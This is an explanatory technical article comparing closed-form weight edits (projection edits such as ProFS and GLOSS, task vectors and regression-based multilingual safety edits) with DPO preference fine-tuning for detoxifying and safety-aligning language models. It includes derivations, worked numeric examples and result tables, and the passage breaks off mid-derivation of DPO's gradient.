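# When closed-form weight edits can replace preference fine-tuning

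## What are preference fine-tuning and closed-form weight edits?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it uses in its calculations, which developers set in stages. They first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, then use supervised fine-tuning to train it to imitate good example answers. Many developers also add a third stage, preference fine-tuning, in which they give the model pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

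Preference fine-tuning searches for new weights by repeating small steps. At each step, a program uses the gradient to find the direction in which a small change to the weights would reduce the training error fastest, then moves the weights slightly in that direction. A closed-form weight edit calculates the new weights directly from a formula, using measurements from the model or the weights of existing models. This usually takes much less computation than fine-tuning.

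### Preference pairs

Each training example for preference fine-tuning consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋. A person can choose between the responses, but a second language model now often does this. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes one such procedure for a family of Japanese and English models. The developers sampled four answers to each prompt from their own supervised model, had a judge model score them, and paired the best with the worst. For ordinary prompts, they kept a pair only if the best answer scored above 6 out of 10 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. They also discarded pairs in which one answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other, so that the model would not simply learn to prefer a certain length. That left 154,561 pairs for the model with 8 billion weights. The developers went through these pairs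 twice in batches of 256, updating the weights about 1,200 times.

Other developers work at a similar scale. The preference stage for Olmo 3, an open model family, used about 260,000 pairs, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

Research on editing often uses much narrower data. For *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) built 24,576 pairs in which a neutral continuation of a Wikipedia sentence is preferred to a toxic one. These pairs isolate a single behaviour, while the pairs for LLM-jp-4 mix mathematics, code, conversation and safety. A formula that can replace training on the toxicity pairs may have no equivalent for such a mixture.

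### The DPO loss

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older way to use preference data, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists heavy computation and unstable training among the drawbacks of this approach. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that doesn't need the separate reward model. DPO is the form of preference fine-tuning that researchers have most directly compared with weight edits.

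The derivation is short. Suppose a model should earn a high reward r(x, y) without drifting far from a frozen starting model, the reference model, and let a positive number β set the price of drifting. The ideal model then gives each response the probability

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is very expensive to estimate, since it sums over every possible response. But solve the equation for the reward, and Z(x) ends up in a term that depends on the prompt alone. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, the chance that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. So the awkward term cancels, and what remains is a loss with no reward model in it. For one pair:

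loss = −log σ(β · m)

m = log [π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)] − log [π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response y, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. π_ref(y | x) is the probability of the same response under the reference model. The logarithm is natural, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin m measures how much more strongly the trained model favours the preferred response than the reference model does. The training objective is to minimise the average loss over all pairs.

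For example, a preferred response might have a log-probability of −40 under the reference model, and the rejected response −42. Before training, the two models are identical, so m = 0, σ(0) = 0.5, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. If training moves the log-probabilities to −38 and −45, the preferred response has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 3, so m = 5. With β = 0.1, the loss is then −log σ(0.5), or about 0.474. With β = 0.5, the value in the LLM-jp-4 recipe, it is −log σ(2.5), or about 0.079, so further training on this pair can reduce its loss only slightly.

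The loss depends only on how much the preferred response gains relative to the rejected one, so it can decrease even when the preferred response becomes less probable. It would be the same if the preferred response's log-probability had fallen from −40 to −41 while the rejected one's fell from −42 to −48.

The gradient scales each pair's contribution by σ(−β · m). This factor starts at 0.5 for every pair, so all pairs count equally in the first step. In the example, it has dropped to 0.38 with β = 0.1 and to 0.08 with β = 0.5. After the first step, the pairs that the model still gets wrong count most. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

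Rafailov and colleagues use "closed form" in a different sense, to describe the equation for π*. That equation specifies probabilities but not the weights that would produce them, so finding those weights still takes gradient training.

### Where an edit acts in a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of d numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. It is the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added. A layer can affect later layers only through this stream.

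Each layer has two parts. An attention block brings in information from other tokens. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron; some authors say feed-forward block) then processes each token's vector h separately, using two matrices. The first compares h with several thousand stored patterns k₁, k₂, … and so produces one coefficient aᵢ for each. The second, the output matrix W, holds one "value vector" vᵢ for each pattern. The block adds their weighted sum to the residual stream:

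MLP(h) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, with aᵢ = f(kᵢ · h)

where f is a fixed nonlinear function. This way of writing the block comes from Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. The value vectors stay the same whatever the input, and only the coefficients vary. To find out what a value vector does, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores, and looked at which tokens came out on top. In the small model GPT-2, one value vector raises the scores of "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Another does the same for "which", "whose" and "whom".

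GPT-2 medium, which was used in much of the early work, has 24 layers with 4,096 value vectors each, about 98,000 in all, and each vector is 1,024 numbers long. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000, each 4,096 numbers long. Newer models such as Llama use a gated MLP, which multiplies each coefficient by a further factor that depends on the input. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) shows that the output is still a weighted sum of value vectors, so an edit to W means the same thing in old and new models.

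Roughly, W determines what an MLP block can add to the residual stream, and the patterns kᵢ determine when the block adds it. Editing W changes only what that block can add, but later blocks then receive a different residual stream, which may change their coefficients.

### Directions, projections and the singular value decomposition

A direction is a vector u of length one. The amount of u in another vector v is their dot product, u · v. Most editing work is based on the hope that a behaviour corresponds to one or a few directions in the residual stream.

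There is some evidence for this with toxicity. Lee and colleagues fitted a direction to the last-layer vectors of GPT-2 medium to separate toxic from harmless comments, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. This shows only that the vectors contain the information, so they also subtracted the direction from the residual stream during text generation, and the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245. Adding or subtracting a direction at run time, without changing the weights, is called activation steering.

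A projection makes the removal exact. Let u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (2, 1). Their dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the part of v that lies along u is 2u = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting this from v leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a dot product of zero with u. If P = uuᵀ, then Pv is the part of v along u, and (I − P)v is the rest, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. For several directions at right angles to one another, P is the sum of their individual matrices.

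A projection edit applies this to the output matrix W of an MLP block, replacing W with (I − P)W. This removes the component along u from every value vector, so the block's output has no component along u, whatever the coefficients are. The residual stream can still have one, because attention blocks, unedited MLP blocks and the token's initial vector can all contribute to it.

The directions usually come from a singular value decomposition (SVD). Someone runs a model on pairs of texts with and without some behaviour, subtracts one internal vector from the other in each pair, and stacks the differences as the rows of a matrix. The SVD finds the direction that accounts for as much as possible of the rows' total squared length, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. For example, with the three differences (2, 0), (3, 1) and (4, −1), the top direction is almost exactly horizontal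 and accounts for about 94% of the total. The top k directions span the behaviour subspace, and keeping only those gives the best rank-k approximation of the matrix.

One direction may well be too few to capture a behaviour. When Yang and colleagues applied an SVD to 128 toxicity-related value vectors of GPT-2 medium, the top three directions corresponded to curses, milder insults and sexual terms. Because the SVD ranks directions by singular value rather than by meaning, someone still has to decide how many of them belong to the behaviour.

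### Two kinds of closed-form edit

An *activation-based* edit is computed from the model's internal vectors on some examples. The simplest case is the projection edit. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version called ProFS and tests it directly against DPO. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) instead treats the edit as a regression problem, which allows it to push outputs towards something new, while a projection can only delete. It solves for the weight change that best moves the outputs for one batch of activations to a given target while keeping the outputs for another batch the same, with a penalty on large changes. An SVD then reduces the solution to a low rank.

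A *checkpoint-based* edit starts from saved copies of weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as fine-tuned weights minus starting weights, entry by entry:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_start

The edited model has weights θ + λτ, where θ is the weights of any model with the same architecture and λ is a scale the user chooses by testing on held-out data. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.56, its entry in τ is 0.06. Applying the edit to the starting model with λ = 0.5 gives 0.53, while λ = −1 gives 0.44, which moves the weight in the opposite direction from fine-tuning. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) uses the same definition and adds several task vectors, each with its own λ.

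Adding a task vector τ to its own starting model with λ = 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly. If the fine-tuning was DPO, the edit matches DPO perfectly but saves no work, because somebody had to run DPO to get τ. A task vector saves work only if people can reuse it on a different model, at a different scale, or in combination with others. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a method as training-free if it works without gradient-based optimisation. Activation-based edits meet that standard, but checkpoint-based edits meet it only if we ignore the earlier training.

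### What a substitute would save

Closed-form edits most clearly reduce the amount of data needed. Building the 154,561 preference pairs for LLM-jp-4 required sampling four answers per prompt and scoring them with a large judge model. An activation-based edit can work from a few hundred pairs.

Whether saving compute is a good reason to use a closed-form edit depends on the developer's budget. Uppaal and colleagues describe preference training as expensive, while Rafailov and colleagues call DPO "computationally lightweight". Both are right, because DPO takes little compute compared with reinforcement learning but a lot compared with an SVD. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives figures for a model with 32 billion weights. Trying out a full set of learning rates for DPO took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per job. At the developers' price of $2 per GPU-hour, a job that ran for all of that time would cost about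 $2,300, compared with $2.75 million for the whole model. That is negligible for a large developer, but it may be enough to make a small group choose a closed-form edit when it wants to change one behaviour in a downloaded model.

Si and colleagues point out that users can log a training-free intervention, give it a version number and easily roll it back. Anyone who keeps the old checkpoint can also roll back a DPO run. Undoing a projection requires saved information too, because the edited weights no longer contain the deleted part, but this can be a small, separate record. Ten directions in one MLP output matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, together with what they removed, come to about 184,000 numbers, or 0.3% of the matrix. People can also try to read the directions by checking which tokens they promote, though this works only up to a point. In the GPT-2 value vectors that Geva and colleagues had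 graduate students annotate, 37% of the top tokens fitted a recognisable concept, against 16% for random vectors.

### Three strengths of substitution

To say that an edit "can replace" DPO could mean at least three things.

- Weight-level substitution: the edit makes the same change to the weights as the training run.
- In-distribution substitution: the edited and the trained model behave the same way on data like the training pairs.
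- General substitution: they also behave the same way on new kinds of prompt, and the edit leaves other behaviours as the training run would have left them.

Weight-level substitution is the most demanding kind and implies the others, since two models with identical weights are the same model. General substitution implies in-distribution substitution. The reverse implications do not hold. Very different weight changes can produce the same outputs on a limited set of prompts but different outputs on other prompts. For example, an edit that stops a model from insulting people might also stop it from quoting an insult in a court transcript, which a well-trained model would still do. A user who wants an alternative to DPO that uses less compute needs general substitution, but does not need the weights to match.

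A weight-level comparison of a closed-form edit with fine-tuning has to compare the changes they make to the weights rather than the resulting weights, because fine-tuning moves weights so little. Lee and colleagues found that DPO lowered GPT-2 medium's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, yet every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its counterpart before DPO (1 means the same direction). Even the original model, with no edit at all, would therefore look like a close match to the DPO model if only the weights were compared.

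The distinction between familiar and new data is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Lee and colleagues trained on continuations of Wikipedia sentences but tested on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text. The test uses new prompts to measure the same behaviour, and it covers no other behaviour apart from general language quality. If an edit matches DPO on a test like this, that is stronger evidence than a match on held-out training pairs, but it is far from enough to show that the edit can replace DPO in general.

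## How does a projection edit work, and how does it compare with DPO?

ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces) is a method for choosing which directions a projection edit should delete. Like DPO, it starts from pairs of texts, here one toxic and one harmless. Uppaal and colleagues treat the difference between the two texts' internal vectors as a noisy sample of toxicity. They find the directions that many of these differences share and remove them from the upper MLP blocks.

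### From sentence pairs to an edited matrix

For each layer that it edits, ProFS goes through five steps.

1. Run the model on N pairs and record one vector per sentence at that layer: tᵢ for the toxic sentence of pair i, and cᵢ for the harmless one.
2. Take the differences tᵢ − cᵢ and stack them as the rows of a matrix T₀.
3. Average the harmless vectors to get the corpus mean μ, and remove its direction from every row: T = T₀(I − P_μ), where P_μ = μμᵀ/‖μ‖².
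4. Apply an SVD to T and keep the top k directions v₁, …, v_k. They span the behaviour subspace, and P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_kv_kᵀ projects onto it.
5. Replace the output matrix W of the layer's MLP block with (I − P)W.

Step 3, which Uppaal and colleagues call centering, is needed because the corpus mean μ encodes the most common words. In layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, the tokens it promotes most include the comma, "and", "the" and "in". Toxic and harmless sentences contain different amounts of this direction, so some of it remains in the differences. Without centering, the top direction that the SVD returns is almost the same as μ.

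Suppose the first coordinate of a vector tracks common words, the second toxicity and the third the topic. A toxic sentence has the vector (9, 2, 4) and its harmless partner has (6, 0, 4), so the difference is (3, 2, 0). An SVD of this one row returns the direction (0.83, 0.55, 0), and deleting that direction would mostly damage the model's handling of common words. If μ points along the first axis, centering removes the first coordinate and leaves (0, 2, 0), so the edit deletes only the toxicity coordinate.

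Uppaal and colleagues tried the edit without centering on GPT-2 medium. Toxicity fell to 9.9%, far lower than with centering. But perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 29.7 to 94.9, and the model began to produce nonsense. Nonsense contains few insults, so a toxicity score is hard to interpret without a perplexity score.

To apply the formula, the user must choose how many directions to delete and in which layers. Uppaal and colleagues first chose the number of directions, k, with a statistical rule that separates signal from noise in the singular values. The rule mostly gave 2 or 3. They then tuned k by validation and settled on 2 for GPT-2 medium and 10 for larger models.

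The choice of layers matters even more. Editing layers 15 to 24 of GPT-2 medium reduced toxicity from 48.0% to 26.8%, while editing layers 1 to 10 raised it to 74.6%. Editing all 24 layers left toxicity at 49.8% and raised perplexity to 46. So ProFS has no training loop, but it does require a small search, evaluating the edited model at each setting.

### The factor model and the recovery bound

Why should the top directions of T have anything to do with toxicity? Uppaal and colleagues answer with a factor model, which writes each sentence vector as a sum of a few components:

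tᵢ = aᵢμ + Bfᵢ + Hzᵢ + noise

cᵢ = bᵢμ + Hzᵢ + noise

The k columns of B are the toxic directions, and fᵢ lists how much of each the toxic sentence contains. H and zᵢ do the same for topic and context. The numbers aᵢ and bᵢ give the amount of common-word content. Both sentences of a pair share the same context, so Hzᵢ cancels in the difference, and centering removes the μ terms. That leaves

T = F(B*)ᵀ + G

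where F stacks the fᵢ as rows, B* is B with the μ direction removed, and G is the remaining noise. With no noise, the top k directions of the SVD would span exactly the columns of B*. With noise, a standard result on how SVDs respond to disturbance limits the error:

‖P − P*‖ ≤ C_k · ‖G‖ / σ_k(F(B*)ᵀ)

P* is the projection onto the true toxic subspace, and C_k is a constant. The norm ‖·‖ is the most that a matrix can stretch a unit vector. The left side is 0 if the SVD has found the right subspace, and 1 if it has missed some toxic direction completely. On the right, ‖G‖ is the size of the noise in the direction where it is largest. The denominator is the k-th singular value of the signal, which measures the strength of the weakest of the k toxic directions. A strong signal for swearing therefore doesn't help the SVD find a fainter kind of toxicity.

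For a single toxic direction and purely random noise, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√D, where D is the length of the vectors. GPT-2 medium has D = 1,024, so this sum is about 0.17 with 50 pairs, 0.08 with 500 and 0.06 with 1,000. Measured toxicity levels off in a similar way, from 40.7% after an edit based on 5 pairs to 30.6% with 50, 26.8% with 500 and 26.6% with 1,000. This is only weak evidence for the theory, because the constant is unknown and many estimators would show the same pattern.

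The weakest assumption is that the context shared by the two texts in each pair cancels out. The toxic text is a new continuation of the same opening words, so the two texts often end up on different subjects. In one pair, the harmless text describes a film made of interviews with artists and journalists, while the toxic text is a crude joke about a dumpster fire. In another, the supposedly toxic text is an inoffensive sentence about netball.

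These leftovers show up in the SVD. The first two directions in layer 14 of GPT-2 medium promote swear words, but the third promotes words like "disclaimer" and "opinion", and the fourth promotes "nation", "continent" and "empire". If context cancelled out, the third and fourth directions would not be there. The edit keeps them with k = 2 but would delete them with k = 4. Uppaal and colleagues warn that such methods are highly sensitive to the choice of singular vectors.

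The bound covers only how well the method finds the directions. Even if the method recovered the subspace perfectly, experiments would still be needed to test whether deleting those directions makes the model less toxic and whether it harms the model's other capabilities.

### ProFS against DPO

Uppaal and colleagues compared the two methods on five models. They computed each ProFS edit from 500 pairs and trained DPO on 2,000, with β = 0.1, until the loss on held-out pairs stopped improving. They trained the four larger models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a low-rank update to add to them. They gave each model the 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text and scored the continuations with Detoxify, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. The figures are averages over three random samples of pairs.

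| Model | Toxicity (%): unedited | DPO | ProFS | Perplexity: unedited | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.0 | 36.4 | 26.8 | 29.7 | 29.9 | 32.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5 | 36.4 | 30.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.5 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5 | 45.3 | 43.5 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3 | 43.7 | 37.4 | 13.2 | 14.0 | 14.5 |

ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO on four of the five models, using a quarter of the data. On OPT, though, neither method reduced toxicity much, and the gap between them is about the size of the variation between runs. ProFS also reduced language quality more, raising perplexity by 7 to 10% on every model except OPT, while DPO raised it by 5% on GPT-J and by 2% or less on the others.

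DPO won on Mistral-SFT, the only one of the five models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. One model is weak evidence, but this case is the closest to how people use DPO.

Uppaal and colleagues also measured the larger models' accuracy on seven standard tests of reading, reasoning and knowledge. The edit barely changed the averages, with Mistral 7B scoring 64.2% before it and 63.6% after. Some individual scores fell more. On WinoGrande, for example, a test in which the model must work out what a pronoun refers to, the score fell from 74.0% to 71.0%, while DPO left it at 74.0%.

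Toxicity suits a projection edit because swear words correspond closely to directions in the residual stream. To test a broader preference, Uppaal and colleagues used HH-Golden, a set of conversations whose preferred answers come from GPT-4 and are meant to be helpful and harmless. They applied each method to Mistral 7B using 500 examples, then had GPT-4o mini compare each resulting model's answers with the original model's. The ProFS model won 78.2% of comparisons and the DPO model won 74.1%.

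This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the comparison was against a base model with no instruction training, which is easy to beat, and 500 examples is very few for DPO. Some of the winning answers are also odd. For a prompt about how to steal colleagues' banking passwords with a fake website, the edited model's answer was first that it was impossible, then that the user would "probably succeed", and then that the user would probably get caught. The judge preferred this to the original model's answer, a confused but harmless explanation of website encryption.

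### Did DPO have enough data?

The main comparison uses 2,000 pairs, about 8% of the 24,576 in the toxicity set. Lee and colleagues generated the toxic half of each pair automatically, so the smaller number was not due to a shortage of data.

Yang and colleagues trained DPO on all 24,576 pairs, which reduced the toxicity score of GPT-2 medium by 61%, from 0.545 to 0.210. In the earlier comparison by Uppaal and colleagues, DPO reduced the same model's score by 24% and ProFS reduced it by 44%. The difference is larger for Mistral 7B. Yang and colleagues reduced its score by 62% with DPO, compared with 14% for DPO and 28% for ProFS in the earlier comparison.

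These numbers are only partly comparable. Both teams used the same models, the same 1,199 prompts, the same classifier and pairs from the same source. But Yang and colleagues always generated the most probable next token, and their unedited GPT-2 medium scored 0.545, while the other team's scored 0.480. A difference in protocol must explain that gap, since nobody had changed the model. The six-point difference between DPO's 0.210 and the edit's 26.8% therefore doesn't show that DPO is better. Percentage reductions are a little safer to compare, but they can also depend on how the text was generated. Still, DPO can probably bring GPT-2 medium's toxicity well below 36%, because a difference in decoding is unlikely to turn a 24% reduction into one of 61%.

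However, some evidence suggests that more data barely helps DPO. When Uppaal and colleagues varied the number of preference pairs, toxicity was 46.1% with 100 pairs, 37.6% with both 500 and 1,000, and 36.4% with 2,000. The stopping rule may be responsible. It monitors the loss on held-out pairs, which can level off while the model's output is still changing. If so, the DPO runs had too few training steps as well as too little data.

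Yang and colleagues report log-perplexity, and their figures imply that the stronger DPO runs also raised perplexity, by about 7% for GPT-2 medium and about 28% for Mistral 7B. ProFS raised it by 9% and 7%. So on GPT-2 medium, DPO with the full data set looks better than ProFS on toxicity and no worse on language quality, while on Mistral it removed more toxicity but raised perplexity much more. A fair comparison, which none of these papers makes, would vary the strength of both methods and measure toxicity at equal perplexity, with DPO trained on the full data set.

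The data-budget objection doesn't undermine the claim that ProFS works better than DPO when data is scarce. With 50 pairs, ProFS brought GPT-2 medium down to 30.6%, while DPO left it at 47.4%, almost where it started. Someone who has only a few dozen examples of an unwanted behaviour therefore has a good reason to prefer the edit. The time saved is less persuasive at this scale. With 500 pairs on one GPU, ProFS took 16 seconds and DPO took 187, a difference that would matter little to anyone who already has 24,576 pairs.

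### One subspace for all layers

ProFS estimates a separate subspace for each layer. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these estimates are bad and that the layers should share one. Its method is GLOSS (Global Toxic Subspace Suppression).

They first tested whether an edit needs a subspace at all by switching off the most toxic value vectors in GPT-2 medium and a small Qwen3 model. Setting the coefficients of the 500 most toxic vectors to zero lowered the toxicity score by only 0.08 on GPT-2 and 0.04 on Qwen3. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *GloSS over Toxicity*, an earlier version of the work, that toxicity could even rebound as they suppressed more vectors.

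They attribute this to the remaining value vectors, which can combine to recreate the toxic direction. Suppose toxicity is the direction (0, 1), and someone deletes the value vector (0, 1). The block still has the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Neither looks especially toxic, but with coefficients 1 and −1 they add up to (0, 2). A projection prevents this because it turns both vectors into (1, 0), and no combination of those has a toxic component. Negative coefficients do occur in practice, and several value vectors that look harmless promote swear words when their sign is reversed.

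The deletion test does not prove this explanation, because 500 vectors are only about half a percent of the total in GPT-2 medium, and many mildly toxic ones may have remained. Either way, toxicity is spread too widely for a short list of vectors to capture it, which is a good argument for projections.

Duan and colleagues argue against separate subspaces, starting from the factor model. They multiply the toxic term Bfᵢ by a number α that measures how strongly a given layer expresses toxicity. A small α shrinks the denominator of the recovery bound, so the SVD may return mostly noise. They checked this on the small Qwen3 model with 500 pairs. In layers 21 and 22 the top direction promoted swear words, but in layer 27 it promoted "Conference", "Broadcasting" and "Historic", and ProFS would delete that direction as if it were toxic.

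Duan and colleagues' evidence that the layers share toxic directions is mixed. Some directions from neighbouring layers are almost identical, with cosine similarities close to 1. They also multiplied a toxic direction from a middle layer by 100 and added it to average vectors from the first and last layers, which turned the top tokens into swear words. But any direction that promotes swear words would do this if it were large enough to outweigh the original vector, so the test shows little about what those layers do.

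GLOSS first collects candidate directions from all layers, as ProFS does. It then scores each candidate by how many of its top tokens appear on a list of bad words, and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. Finally, it finds the main directions among those that remain and projects them out of every edited layer. The resulting subspace has between 5 and 14 dimensions, less than 0.5% of the dimensions in the residual stream. The word list makes the method easy to understand, but it biases the edit towards explicit language. The edit may miss insults that use only polite words, although a user could replace the list with a classifier.

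Duan and colleagues compared GLOSS with three other ways of changing the weights: ProFS, DPO and supervised safety tuning, which trains a model to imitate safe text. GLOSS and ProFS used 500 pairs each, while DPO and supervised safety tuning used 2,000 each. The table gives toxicity scores on the same 1,199 prompts as before.

| Model | Unedited | Supervised tuning | DPO | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
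| Qwen3-4B | 0.471 | 0.441 | 0.368 | 0.277 | 0.262 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.415 | 0.392 | 0.317 | 0.253 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.416 | 0.292 | 0.227 | 0.214 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.453 | 0.429 | 0.367 | 0.374 | 0.283 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.368 | 0.275 | 0.296 | 0.245 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 | 0.387 | 0.291 | 0.231 | 0.228 |

GLOSS has the lowest score on every model, and it also came first among these four methods on a second set of about 1,500 longer prompts. Its lead over ProFS is large on Qwen3-8B and GPT-J but tiny on Gemma. It also did less damage than ProFS, with lower perplexity on all six models. When Duan and colleagues deleted a random subspace of the same size from Qwen3-8B as a control, toxicity did not fall and perplexity rose more than with GLOSS, which supports GLOSS's choice of directions.

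DPO still had the lowest perplexity of the three on every model, so the comparison again mixes a gain in one measure with a loss in another. On Qwen3-4B, GLOSS raised perplexity by 18% and DPO by 8%. Text can also have low toxicity and still be poor. One Qwen3-8B continuation that Duan and colleagues present as a success only repeats the sentence "I'm not interested in your business".

The DPO baseline has the same data problem as before, and its results are also unstable. Both teams trained DPO on GPT-J with 2,000 pairs and the same main settings, but toxicity fell by 4% for Uppaal and colleagues and by 19% for Duan and colleagues. Their ProFS scores and perplexities for this model agree almost exactly, so they disagree only on how much DPO reduced toxicity, but that difference is enough to reverse the ranking of DPO and ProFS.

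Results for Llama-3.1-8B allow a rough comparison between GLOSS and DPO trained on the full data set. In tests by Yang and colleagues, DPO with 24,576 pairs cut the model's toxicity by 51% but more than doubled its perplexity. GLOSS cut toxicity by 43% and raised perplexity by 15%. If both results hold up under a common protocol, GLOSS would be the better choice for many users of this model, even though DPO removes more toxicity.

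GLOSS needs more examples than the ProFS results on GPT-2 suggest. With 50 pairs, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score only from 0.452 to 0.428, and it took 500 pairs to reach 0.253. Using 2,000 pairs brought almost no further improvement.

### Edits that aim at a target

Deleting directions is suited to removing an unwanted behaviour, such as swearing, but sometimes a model lacks a response it should have. For example, it may refuse harmful requests in English but comply with the same requests in Bengali. To fix this, an edit has to make the Bengali activations more like the English ones.

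The regression edit in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* first identifies "safety neurons", the MLP coefficients that respond much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. It then changes only the weights that feed into those neurons. Unlike a projection edit, which changes what an MLP block can add to the residual stream, this edit changes when the block adds it.

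Let the rows of X_harm be the vectors that enter a layer when the model reads harmful prompts in, say, Bengali, and let X_safe hold the same for harmless prompts. Let D be the gap between the activations that matching English prompts produce and those that the Bengali prompts produce now. The edit is the weight change Δ that minimises

‖X_harm Δ − D‖² + γ‖X_safe Δ‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

The first term is small if the edit closes the gap. The second is small if harmless prompts produce nearly the same activations as before, and γ sets how much that matters. The third keeps the change small overall. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution directly:

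Δ = Q⁻¹ X_harmᵀ D, with Q = X_harmᵀX_harm + γX_safeᵀX_safe + λI

An example with single numbers in place of matrices shows the trade-off. Let the harmful input be 2, the gap 3 and the harmless input 1, and set γ = λ = 1. Then Δ = (2 × 3)/(4 + 1 + 1) = 1. The harmful output moves by 2 of the desired 3, and the harmless output moves by 1 when it should not move at all. Raising γ to 7 lowers Δ to 0.5, which halves both movements. Real inputs have thousands of dimensions, so harmful and harmless prompts can lie in largely different directions. The edit can then change the harmful outputs with little effect on the harmless ones.

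A final step limits the rank of Δ. The method factors Q as RᵀR, finds the best rank-r approximation of RΔ with an SVD, and multiplies the result by R⁻¹. This gives the exact minimum among all changes of rank r or less. On Llama-3.2-1B, ranks from 4 to 512 gave almost the same level of safety. The solution is exact only for the linear problem, which leaves out the nonlinear function that the MLP block applies afterwards.

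The tests used 313 harmful prompts in each of eight languages, and a separate safety model counted the unsafe answers. The tests include a direct comparison with MPO, a preference fine-tuning method designed for multilingual safety. The table gives the total number of unsafe answers across all eight languages, out of 2,504.

| Model | Unedited | Edit | MPO | MPO and edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 708 | 439 | 489 | 325 |
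| Llama-3.2-3B | 294 | 163 | 232 | 135 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 1,524 | 1,194 | 760 | 475 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 537 | 246 | 31 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 615 | 326 | 100 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 644 | 224 | 187 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 282 | 125 | 84 | 29 |

The edit made every model safer overall, though it made both Llama models slightly less safe in Hebrew. Preference fine-tuning with MPO beat the edit on all five Qwen models, sometimes by a wide margin. The gap was largest where the original models were least safe. In Bengali, for example, Qwen2-1.5B gave 187 unsafe answers originally, 150 after the edit, and 21 after MPO.

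The edits mostly preserved general ability, usually changing scores on tests of mathematics and knowledge in several languages by a point or two. This depended on choosing the harmless examples well. In one variant on Llama-3.2-1B, leaving out the examples meant to protect general abilities cut mathematics accuracy from 18.4% to 11.0% and barely changed safety. Neither test measures whether the edited models refuse harmless requests more often, which is a likely side effect of pushing activations towards a pattern associated with refusal.

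Combining MPO with the edit gave the fewest unsafe answers on all seven models, although on Qwen2.5-1.5B it gave only three fewer than MPO alone. On Qwen2.5-3B, the combination gave 60 unsafe answers, compared with 187 for MPO and 224 for the edit. For a developer who can run preference fine-tuning, these results favour adding the edit to it over using the edit as a replacement.

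## Is a projection edit the same as one step of DPO?

Besides comparing the scores of ProFS and DPO, Uppaal and colleagues argue that the two methods change a model in much the same way, and they describe ProFS as a denoised version of a single DPO step. The mathematics supports a weaker claim. Both methods change the weights partly along the same directions, but DPO's step depends on which response people preferred, and a projection hardly does. If the stronger claim were true, it would help to explain the results on toxicity and give some reason to expect similar results for other behaviours.

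### The first gradient of DPO

The derivation uses a very simple model with one weight matrix W. The matrix multiplies a hidden state h, and each token's score is the dot product of the result with that token's output vector w_y. The probability of token y is then

π(y | h) = exp(w_yᵀWh) / Z(h)

where Z(h) makes the probabilities add up to one. A small change to W affects both the token's own score and Z(h), so the gradient of the log-probability has two terms:

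∇ log π(y | h) = w_y hᵀ − w̄(h) hᵀ = (w_y − w̄(h)) hᵀ

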